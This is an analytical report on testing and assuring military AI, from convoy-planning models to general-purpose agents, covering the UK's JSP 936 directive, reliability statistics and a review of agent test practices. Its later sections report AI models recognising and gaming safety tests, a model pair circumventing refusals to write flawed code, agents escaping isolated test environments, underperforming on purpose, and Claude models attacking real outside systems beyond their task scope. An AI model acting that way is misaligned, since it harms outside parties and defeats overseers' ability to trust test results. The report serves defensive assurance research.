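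Where AI replaces a human decision, the Ministry of Defence allows an easier, comparative claim, which here is that the risk of failure is no greater than when people planned the routes. This is sensible, since human planners also make mistakes, but the Army would have to know how often its own staff choose an unusable road, and it may never have counted. Even at the same failure rate, a model could do more harm, because officers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while one model might send every convoy to the same washed-out bridge on the same night.

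### What JSP 936 requires over a system's life

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory duties and "should" for recommended practice. A project must begin with an ethical risk assessment and repeat it when material changes alter the risk. Assessors combine impact and likelihood into one of five ratings, which determines who approves the project. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks need ministry-wide oversight, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Uses of AI in physical attack get special attention.

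The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned controls work as intended. A team that expects a transport officer to catch the planner's bad routes can therefore give the planner a lower rating than a team that doubts this, and so will face less senior scrutiny. Assurance is meant to find out, among other things, whether the officer does catch them.

The team must then define performance targets for the operating envelope and analyse the hazards that the AI introduces. In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it. If the planner must respect bridge load limits, they can point to the lines that compare a truck's weight with the limit. A model that learned to choose routes from data may contain no such lines. The ministry acknowledges that AI often breaks this traceability, and instead requires the team to show that the training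 method and the data together meet the requirement's intent.

Verification checks that the system meets its requirements, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. Both must cover the operating envelope, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and the team must also show that the system behaves safely on inputs from outside it. After an update, the team must test old behaviours as well as new ones, because retraining can make a model lose abilities it had. The team must also analyse and mitigate any differences between the test environment and the operational system, and much of the argument in an assurance case has to address these differences. Providing evidence that the testing was sufficient, such as how much of the envelope it covered, is recommended but not required.

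A recommendation here is surprising because the ministry relies heavily on testing. It accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a learned model reached an individual decision, but reasons that people can still judge the overall risk from the system's performance.

Once the planner is in service, its users must monitor its performance and check that the environment stays within the operating envelope. If the planner behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Under the directive, the project decides how often to monitor.

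Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. When a system moves from development to operational use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Executive boards must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance with auditable evidence. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, all the major organisations had appointed their officers by the time of a 2025 progress report. Projects must notify these officers if their risk is "medium or high", but the five ratings include neither term.

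The published duties indicate what the ministry wants, but it is hard to tell from outside how far its project teams follow them. The ministry called the directive an "aiming point" and told teams that could not yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how to comply. In November 2024 it had no set competency profiles for AI roles, and much of the supporting guidance existed only in preliminary versions for internal use. The undated *Supporting Resources* page of an AI ethics tool created with Dstl lists the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, as unavailable to the public.

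### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a separate legal review of weapons. Any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their reviews. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol, and the United States, which is not, reviews new weapons under its own policy.

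Reviewers ask, for example, whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. To answer, they need to know what the weapon does. Design drawings and firing trials largely show this for an artillery shell, and a shell from the same production line should behave in much the same way ten years later. The review works best for fixed designs of this kind. A weapon that recognises targets with a learned model can start attacking different objects after a software update, even though its casing, warhead and name have not changed. A significant modification should prompt a new review, but someone has to decide which updates are significant, and the existing test results come from the version before the update.

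The convoy planner would probably never have an Article 36 review, since choosing roads for supply trucks is not normally a means or method of warfare. The same software might need one if the Army used it to route armed drones. JSP 936 does not mention Article 36 by name, but in it the Ministry of Defence requires legal advice at the start of every AI project and at relevant points afterwards. The Ministry also expects the analysis of how people and machines divide the work to supply evidence for legal reviews, so the lawyers depend on much the same evidence as the engineers.

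### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

Suppose the planner has a probability p of failing on each request. The chance that it handles n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, the team needs enough clean trials that a planner as bad as p would get through them by luck at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

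| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at ten convoys a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |

The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by p, so a claim ten times stronger takes ten times as many trials. The 3,000 replayed requests in the example would just about support the claim of less than one failure in 1,000, provided the planner got every one right. A single failure raises the requirement, from 299 trials to 473 for the 1-in-100 claim.

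Good systems can also fail the test. A planner with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requests has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, even though that rate is a tenth of what the claim allows.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent, come from real use and involve an unchanged system. A test of 299 requests for the same three roads on the same afternoon contains far fewer than 299 independent trials, because whatever makes the planner fail once will probably make it fail again. Each kind of request also has to occur in the same proportion as in service. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another.

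The condition that the system stays unchanged is probably the hardest to accept. If the planner fails on its 250th request and the developers fix the fault, the count goes back to zero because the fix may have introduced a new fault. The potential harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Developers who update a model every month may never complete a long test on any version, and an AI agent that keeps a memory changes even without an update.

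Someone also has to recognise each failure, and the outcome alone may not reveal it. A convoy can take a dangerous road and still arrive safely.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a record without failures. If software has run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running the next 100 without one is about 91%, and the chance for the next 1,000 is 50%. The observer would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure to expect even odds of a billion more.

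A prior opinion about a system's reliability can make the conclusion stronger, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one of their examples, the buyer wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the buyer must essentially have believed it before testing began.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would have to run it for about 10 billion hours to expect one failure, which would take 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

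Finding and fixing faults makes a system more reliable, but further gains take longer and longer. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, while the total running time rose by a factor of nearly 12. This happens because common faults show up early, and the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Across 1,000 installations, each of those faults would still cause an error about every five years.

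Redundancy seems more promising, but the expected gain depends on the programs failing independently, as Butler and Finelli explain. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, a system that follows the majority should fail only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same problem affects the officer who checks the convoy planner, because if both rely on the same old map, neither will detect that a bridge is gone.

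These results are from 1993, and computers have since made testing much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that simulation now allows far more trials. The limit then becomes whether people can trust the simulator and the way it judges correct answers. If it models mud badly, even a million simulated convoy runs provide little evidence of how a convoy would cope with mud. Littlewood and Strigini still considered their basic message valid, but rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling. What testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

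Many defence systems do not need airliner levels of reliability. For a convoy planner, one failure in 1,000 may be good enough, and ten months of trials could show it. Ashmore (2014), writing from within Dstl, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to demand a number, and a team that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The impossibility results rule out any claim that testing alone has shown a complex system to be safe to one in a billion, but they are not a good reason to skip measurements a team can make.

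### Average scores and rare failures

Even a well-supported failure rate is an average, so it is a poor measure of expected harm when some failures are much worse than others. Suppose the team tests the planner on 10,000 requests, of which 100 involve flooding. If the planner got half of the flood cases wrong and everything else right, it would score 99.5%. It would get the same score with 50 mistakes on dry roads, even if each of those caused only a twenty-minute delay and each mistake in a flood meant the loss of a convoy.

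An average over many cases can also hide inconsistency on a single case. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which models gave different answers to the same input while their overall scores looked stable. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* found something similar when it required models to be right every time. A transport officer who submits a request once sees only one of the answers the model might give.

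The team can address this by testing flood cases separately, but the same arithmetic then applies to those cases alone. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 in floods takes 299 flood requests without a failure. If floods make up 1% of ordinary requests, the team would need about 30,000 ordinary requests to collect that many. It can instead create flood cases deliberately, but the overall score from such a test no longer estimates the failure rate in service. Testers can also do this only for rare conditions they already know about.

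An opponent can also make a rare condition more common. If an opponent learns that the planner handles flooded roads badly, they can open a dam, and most of the requests that week may then involve flooded roads.

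## Why tests say less about general-purpose AI agents

The convoy planner takes a request and returns a route, and a transport officer can judge each route separately. Suppose the Army replaces it with an agent ordered to keep a brigade supplied for a week. The agent reads logistics reports, consults weather and intelligence feeds, remembers earlier convoys, hands parts of the job to other agents and reassigns trucks as things change. Testers can still run it thousands of times and count the failures, but it is much harder to explain why the agent should fail at the same rate in service.

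Armed forces are starting to adopt general-purpose AI agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence existing test methods can justify in agents that do this kind of work. They concluded that the public record supports only narrow claims about such agents.

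### The review of 240 test practices

Richard and colleagues studied AI agents in command and control, the work of directing forces towards a mission. They screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 separate practices. They counted a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life, and by what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists.

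They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, and kept the eight assumptions that a description stated or directly implied. They compared these with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory, and used five imagined military scenarios to trace the consequences. Seven of the assumptions concern the system itself, and the eighth, that a human operator can supervise it, concerns human control.

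The team did not test any agents. They inferred their conclusions from how agents work and how public documents describe testing. Classified programmes may already use better methods. The review is good evidence of a gap in the published methods, but it cannot show how often that gap would cause a failure in the field.

The gap lies in the argument that links the evidence to the claim, as it did when the Army took the convoy planner to eastern Europe. Each of the assumptions is a statement which that argument needs, such as "the agent in service is the agent we tested". If one is false, the project team can meet every procedural requirement and still have no good reason to believe the claim.

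### What an agent will do, read and connect to

Testers cannot try every input, so they sort inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try a few from each, especially near the boundaries. This works if they can specify the range of relevant behaviour in advance. For an agent, testers have to judge the whole sequence of steps it takes, called a trajectory. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible trajectories, and two requests that look alike can lead to very different trajectories.

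In one of the scenarios, an agent that allocates forces proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the first. A longer list of units would not help, because the danger comes from the combination of unit, timing and plan. Checking only the final plan can also miss earlier failures, such as an unsafe order issued before the agent reached an acceptable answer.

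Test designers also assume they can specify the inputs, but an agent selects many of its own by deciding what to look up. Richard and colleagues imagine one that maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships and decides which radars, aircraft and submarine sensors to query, based on where it estimates the picture has gaps. If it misses a gap, it won't query the sensor that could have filled it.

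Suppose testers run this agent with and without jamming. Under jamming it switches to different sensors, and the picture gets worse. The testers can measure the combined effect, but they can't easily separate the effect of the jamming from that of the change of sensors. They would need to do so to predict how the agent would perform with a different group of ships. An opponent may also have planted instructions in the material the agent retrieves. A language model can follow such text as if it were a command, and checking the data's format will not catch it.

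Tests of how systems work together rely on a fixed list of connections to databases, platforms and tools. In the coalition scenario, each ally has its own agent, and an orchestrating system combines their outputs. When another country joins, it brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authorisation. Although this formally adds only one connection, it makes both the certified list and the record of which nation is responsible for what out of date.

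The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten connected systems form 45 pairs and about a thousand possible groupings, while twenty form 190 pairs and about a million groupings. Conventional military networks grow too, but somebody usually has to build each new interface, which gives testers a chance to intervene. An agent may start using a new source or pass work to a new subagent without anyone building an interface.

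### The same agent from one run to the next

Failure-free testing treats repeated trials as independent draws from a stable process. Language models already make this assumption harder to justify because they can answer the same input differently. In an agent, each output becomes part of the next input, so a small early difference can change everything after it. Two headquarters could give the same planning agent the same objective and information and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake. Both plans might be good. To judge the planning system, testers would have to measure how much its plans and planning times vary.

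Trials that share a scenario or a memory are not independent either. If every pair of n trials has the same correlation r, they carry about as much information about the average failure rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent trials. With 300 trials and a correlation of just 0.01, that comes to 75. A team that overlooks the correlation will report a far narrower margin of error than it has earned.

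Persistent memory can also make test evidence out of date without triggering a retest. A test result is usually treated as valid until someone declares a change to the system, and the retesting that JSP 936 requires after an update follows this logic. The maritime agent passes its picture from one watch to the next, including conclusions it drew from earlier observations, without marking which parts are observations and which are conclusions. An officer coming on duty may inherit a contact labelled hostile and be unable to tell whether a sensor reported it or the agent inferred it two watches ago. By then the agent may behave differently from the one that passed the tests, but nothing prompts a retest because its software version is the same. Freezing the memory would keep the evidence valid, but it would also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

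A test also needs a fixed objective to judge the agent against, but agents break a broad goal into smaller ones and revise these as they go, which is much of their value. In one scenario, an agent coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters. It might reorder priorities because new intelligence has arrived, or because it has misread the commander's intent. In both cases, the new list could look identical and the lower headquarters would receive new tasks.

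Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which civilian agents drifted from their assigned goals during long tasks or under pressure. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this drift, but there is no standard criterion for distinguishing it from legitimate adaptation. Testers who can't tell the two apart can't count failures, no matter how many tests they run.

### Parts that do not predict the whole

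Engineers normally test components before assemblies, so that at each stage they can rely on earlier results and concentrate on what is new. This depends on knowing how the components interact. Conventional components exchange data through an interface that engineers specify in advance, but agents often exchange text that one agent writes during the operation and another interprets.

Suppose one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the contradiction, because no single plan contains it. Staff officers might have noticed it while talking to each other, but an orchestrating agent has replaced those conversations. An error can also seem more reliable as agents pass it on. One agent may include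 another's guess in a summary, and a third may then treat it as fact.

The number of tests needed to assess a group of agents together rises steeply with each additional agent, and the results may be too noisy to use. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent methods of coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether AI models, alone or together, could be used to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 300 test cases, and GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus never produced such a program when asked directly, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, did so 2% of the time. When the researchers gave Opus only the harmless part of each task and Llama the rest, the two models succeeded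 43% of the time.

Richard and colleagues describe this as a pair of models that each complied less than 3% of the time. "Complied" is a little loose, because Opus refused, while Llama usually tried but lacked the skill. Each model supplied what the other lacked. The size of the effect also depended on the pair, as another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus.

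The experiment shows that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts has passed its safety test. It does not show how often a team of command-and-control agents would fail, because someone deliberately divided the work to get a harmful result and the experiment did not involve military systems.

Human staff violate most of these assumptions too. Officers vary from day to day, remember things, misread orders and contradict one another, yet armed forces rely on them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks agents are unusable. But commanders trust officers because they have long familiarity with how people fail, because superiors watch officers and because officers can be called to account, rather than because of a statistical test on a frozen version of each one. Little of this carries over to an agent, so the comparison doesn't make test results a better guide to how an agent will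 behave.

### Systems that can recognise a test

An agent can strain all seven assumptions without responding to the test itself. A different problem arises once a system can tell a test from real use, and it should get worse as systems become more capable. The argument has four premises:

- Test results support a claim about service only if the system behaves in much the same way in both.
- A capable system can often tell when it is in a test.
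- Its behaviour can depend on what it concludes.
- Testers cannot reliably remove the clues, or measure the difference and correct for it.

If all four are true, a good test record may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in service, and more trials will not help. Suppose an agent recognises 95% of tests, and breaks a rule once in 1,000 runs when it recognises a test and once in 20 when it does not. Testers will see about one violation in 290 runs, but if the agent never mistakes service for a test, the rate in service will be one in 20. Running ten times as many tests would make the testers' estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in service.

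Few would dispute that tests have to resemble service, but there is good evidence that models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects Anthropic's own figures on how often a model internally treated a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. Anthropic's pipeline, which uses tools for reading a model's internal state, gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a high score for this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

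The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is more mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But as cheema points out, Anthropic's 43% figure doesn't show whether the affected choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

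*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that placed models in a test environment built to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, so good conduct in obvious traps seems a poor guide to conduct elsewhere.

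OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, which one would not expect from the simple version of the argument. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions.

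The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because peralice's added line also hinted at what the test measured. The experiments also used different tasks, and Fable 5.2 may be more responsive than the models Hsu and Arnesen studied. Together, they suggest that a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the testers want. This can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. In a military trial, an agent that infers that the range staff are measuring persistence might ignore a warning it would obey in service. If it expects a test of caution, it might stop for every warning.

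Hsu and Arnesen also showed that a developer can sometimes measure the gap, which weakens the last premise. But they could measure it because OpenAI's models are already widely used, so the company has real decisions to compare with its tests. A defence ministry can build similar records for staff work and logistics in peacetime. It will have very few records of wartime use before a war starts, and the comparison matters most in war.

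Monitoring AI agents once they are in service could make up for some of what tests miss. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Models have also made the opposite mistake of treating the real world as a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. They stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models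 ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and worked for 10 to 34 hours.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages. The model then used one company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database.

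Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents to come to light. The company thought then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it no longer fully accepted that explanation. Its researchers had shown separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from an incident involving that model in isolation, and the instances judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only about 1% of its actions.

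The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the attack, adding signs that the network was real. The model said in 88% of the replays that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish its task.

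The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but in most of Anthropic's replays it carried on.

Anthropic's replays also give experimental support to the worry that an agent's objectives may not stay stable. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An agent on a mission that lasts for days could presumably become less likely to follow an order given at the start in the same way.

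Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It also found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Still, nothing in its checks before release had pointed to misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

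Military exercises often combine live units and working networks with simulated enemies, so test ranges give agents mixed signs of what is real. Range staff therefore can't rely on telling an agent that everything is simulated. They have to check that the range is isolated and would stay isolated if the agent tried to leave. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

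Testers also sometimes choose not to isolate an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident after testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access so that it would have the tools of a real attacker, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents had taken sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. Defence testers face the same trade-off. A more realistic range gives better evidence of how an agent would behave in war, but the agent can also do more damage there if it misjudges where the exercise ends.

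The same confusion could arise after deployment. Armed forces spend far more time training than fighting, so a fielded agent might go through hundreds of exercises before its first real operation. If it had learned to dismiss signs that a situation is real as features of a good simulation, it could treat real people as part of an exercise. This is conjecture, since none of the 2026 incidents involved a fielded military system, but it is a reason to test how an agent responds when it moves from training to operations.

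Even a good test of this would be limited, because nobody can ethically test whether a model would take harmful actions in a real setting that it mistook for a simulation. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and found that two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

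### Present agents and AGI

All seven assumptions about the system can fail without AGI. A mediocre agent with memory, tools and subagents would weaken all of them, while a highly capable model that only answered single questions and had no memory would weaken far fewer. Current systems already show test awareness, although it seems to increase with capability. The ministry therefore has reason to revise its methods for agents whatever it believes about AGI. AGI would add a practically unlimited range of tasks, abilities that testers cannot judge and perhaps strategic behaviour.

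If the Army approved an AGI only for planning convoys and tested it only on that task, the system would still have its other abilities. Users would be tempted to ask it for legal advice or an intelligence assessment, and it might use unrelated skills to carry out a convoy order. Testers would need to sample from all the tasks it might perform, but nobody can list them all. Today's general-purpose models already cause a milder version of this problem.

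Testers might also lose the ability to recognise a wrong answer. Software can check each step of a proof that mathematicians could never have found, but no such checker exists for a campaign plan. If a system planned better than the best officers, those officers might mark an unfamiliar good idea as a mistake and miss a subtle error. Whether AGI would bring this problem depends on its definition. Experts could still mark the work of a "Competent" AGI on DeepMind's scale, but the problem starts somewhere above the "Expert" level.

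A system would be behaving strategically if it deliberately performed well or badly in tests to serve a goal of its own. Test awareness alone does not show this, since a model might behave better in tests merely because training has taught it to associate them with caution. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the AI Security Institute had found by December 2025 that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

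Test statistics would be a less reliable guide to a strategic system than to an unreliable one, because the strategic system's failures would tend to occur where nobody was testing. The usual definitions of AGI do not require strategic behaviour, and a less general system might show it first. The reason to link the two is that a more capable system would be better at such behaviour and harder for testers to catch.

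## What can still be assured

Nobody can yet support the claim that an AI agent running a brigade's supplies is safe. The Army could still support narrower claims, for example that the agent never sends a truck over a bridge whose recorded weight limit is too low. Richard and colleagues derived ten kinds of narrower claim by asking what testers would need to know about an agent for their results to hold in service. These claims address seven of the eight assumptions that agents weaken, but not the eighth, human supervision, because evidence about it must come from experiments on people.

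Each claim concerns whether testers can describe some part of the agent's behaviour, not whether that behaviour is good enough. Many of the methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them for command and control, so one can say only that evidence for these claims looks obtainable.

### A bounded job and rules for each action

An approval for the convoy agent could state that the agent may schedule convoys of up to 20 trucks for one brigade, on surveyed roads, using five named data feeds, for up to a week at a time. Richard and colleagues take this method from automated driving, where developers declare the conditions in which a car may drive itself and then sample test scenarios from across those conditions. With four road conditions, three levels of jamming, five kinds of cargo and four levels of enemy activity, the Army would have 240 combinations and could report how many it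 had tested.

This gives testers a total against which to measure coverage, but the total comes from a list that people wrote. Weather, road types and speeds are fairly easy to list in advance. The conditions of a war are much harder to list, and an opponent will look for conditions missing from it.

Testers also need to recognise a bad sequence of actions when the final result is correct. Suppose the agent cancels a delivery of fuel for ambulances, rearranges the other convoys and then restores the delivery. The finished schedule is correct, but a lost connection halfway through would have left the ambulances without fuel. A program can search the agent's log for any cancellation that comes before its replacement, and this check works however the agent words its reasoning. Officers can review the steps that no rule covers, though this takes a lot of skilled time. No existing method can fully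 specify what counts as correct reasoning on an open-ended mission.

The claim that seems easiest to support is that the agent cannot take certain actions at all. A checker sits at the point where the model's output becomes a command to other software, and blocks any command that breaks a rule. For the convoy agent, the rules might be:

- No truck crosses a bridge whose recorded limit is below the truck's loaded weight.
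- Fuel reserves stay above two days' supply unless a named officer approves.
- No message leaves the brigade's logistics network.
- The agent does not add data feeds, tools or subagents by itself.

The checker enforces these rules whatever the agent was trying to do, but it relies on accurate records. If a flood has weakened the bridge and nobody has updated the limit, the checker will still approve the truck's crossing. A series of permitted actions can also add up to a bad outcome unless somebody has written a rule covering their combined effect.

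Some rules are too vague for an exact check, such as one against delaying medical supplies without good reason. Developers can instead promise a minimum probability that the agent will comply. This promise is weaker than it sounds. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of complying each time it acts and takes 200 independent actions a day, it has only an 82% chance of getting through a day without a breach.

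### Measuring variation and correcting drift

To notice that an agent has changed, its users need to know how much its behaviour normally varies. Testers can measure this by fixing the model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and running the same task many times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise only five times would have a 31% chance of not seeing this behaviour.

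Suppose repeated runs of the convoy agent show that transport officers need to correct 2% of its schedules. In service it produces 200 schedules a week, counting revisions, so officers should correct about four. The project team sets an alarm at ten corrections a week, which chance alone would trigger in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would go off in only about 28% of weeks, so the problem could easily go undetected for a month. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms.

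Gradual change is harder to detect because many monitoring tools keep updating their estimate of what is normal. If the correction rate rose by a tenth every month and the tool adjusted monthly, no single month would look unusual, but the rate would triple in a year. Richard and colleagues therefore advise pairing such a tool with a fixed reference. They also advise protecting the thresholds, since anyone who learned them could keep the agent's behaviour just short of triggering an alarm.

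After an alarm, the team has to find the cause. Suppose the agent starts avoiding the northern road, and its log shows that it consulted a stored note about an ambush there. The team can replay the episode with the recorded inputs, then replay it without the note. If the agent chooses the northern road in the second replay, the note probably caused the change. An officer still has to judge whether avoiding the road was sensible. Replays reproduce only the interactions that the team recorded. The method works best if the agent stores the source of each memory when the memory is created, which few systems do.

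If the ambush report was false, deleting the note may not be enough. The agent may have summarised it, passed it to other agents and built schedules around it. Testers can plant a false note, correct it and time how long it continues to affect decisions. If the effect lasts six hours and a convoy leaves every two hours, about three convoys will leave on false information. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier copy may be quicker, but it discards everything true the agent has learned since that copy was made.

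### Testing agents as a group

The convoy agent might depend on a weather agent, an intelligence agent and an orchestrating agent that divides the work. The Army would then need four more claims: that it has measured how the group behaves compared with its members, and that it can observe the messages between agents, trace a failure to its source, and detect behaviour that arises only in the group.

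Testers can measure the group by rerunning the same scenarios with the agents arranged differently. Richard and colleagues cite recent work in which the software framework connecting the agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model did, so a result for one arrangement is weak evidence about another. They recommend reopening the approval whenever an agent joins or leaves, even if the new agent has passed its own tests. They also recommend attacking the group as a whole, as Jones and colleagues did with their pairs of models, though nobody has published a standard procedure for this.

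Testers can study the messages by distorting them. For example, they might change "road closed until 0600" to "road closed" and see how many agents repeat the error. They can also plant faults from a published catalogue of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. Developers can add separate agents that check each message before passing it on. These would catch a missing or impossible number but not a plausible message that is wrong.

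The evidence is weakest for behaviour that arises only in groups of agents. One proposal tracks 12 measures, including how consistently the agents respond and how they coordinate, but nobody has validated how large a change should cause concern. Testing agents one at a time would also miss a shared weakness. If every agent runs on the same model, they may all fail at once for the same reason. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk, although it gives the Army more combinations to test.

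### Approval with an expiry date

Since an agent's memory can change its behaviour without any declared update, its test evidence needs an expiry date. Some evidence can be gathered only in service, such as how far the agent's memory drifts during a long operation. Richard and colleagues conclude that fielding an agent has to be a continuing decision.

The Army might approve the convoy agent for 30 days in one country. The approval would end early if any of these things happened:

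- A forbidden action got past the checker.
- The alarm for corrected schedules went off twice.
- The supplier changed the model.
- Another agent joined the group.
- The brigade moved beyond the surveyed roads.

When its approval expired, the agent would stop, and transport officers would plan the convoys until someone renewed the approval. The brigade would therefore have to keep officers who still knew how to plan them. Under JSP 936, by contrast, users withdraw a system after it has behaved outside acceptable bounds. With an expiry date, the agent would stop even if nobody had noticed a problem.

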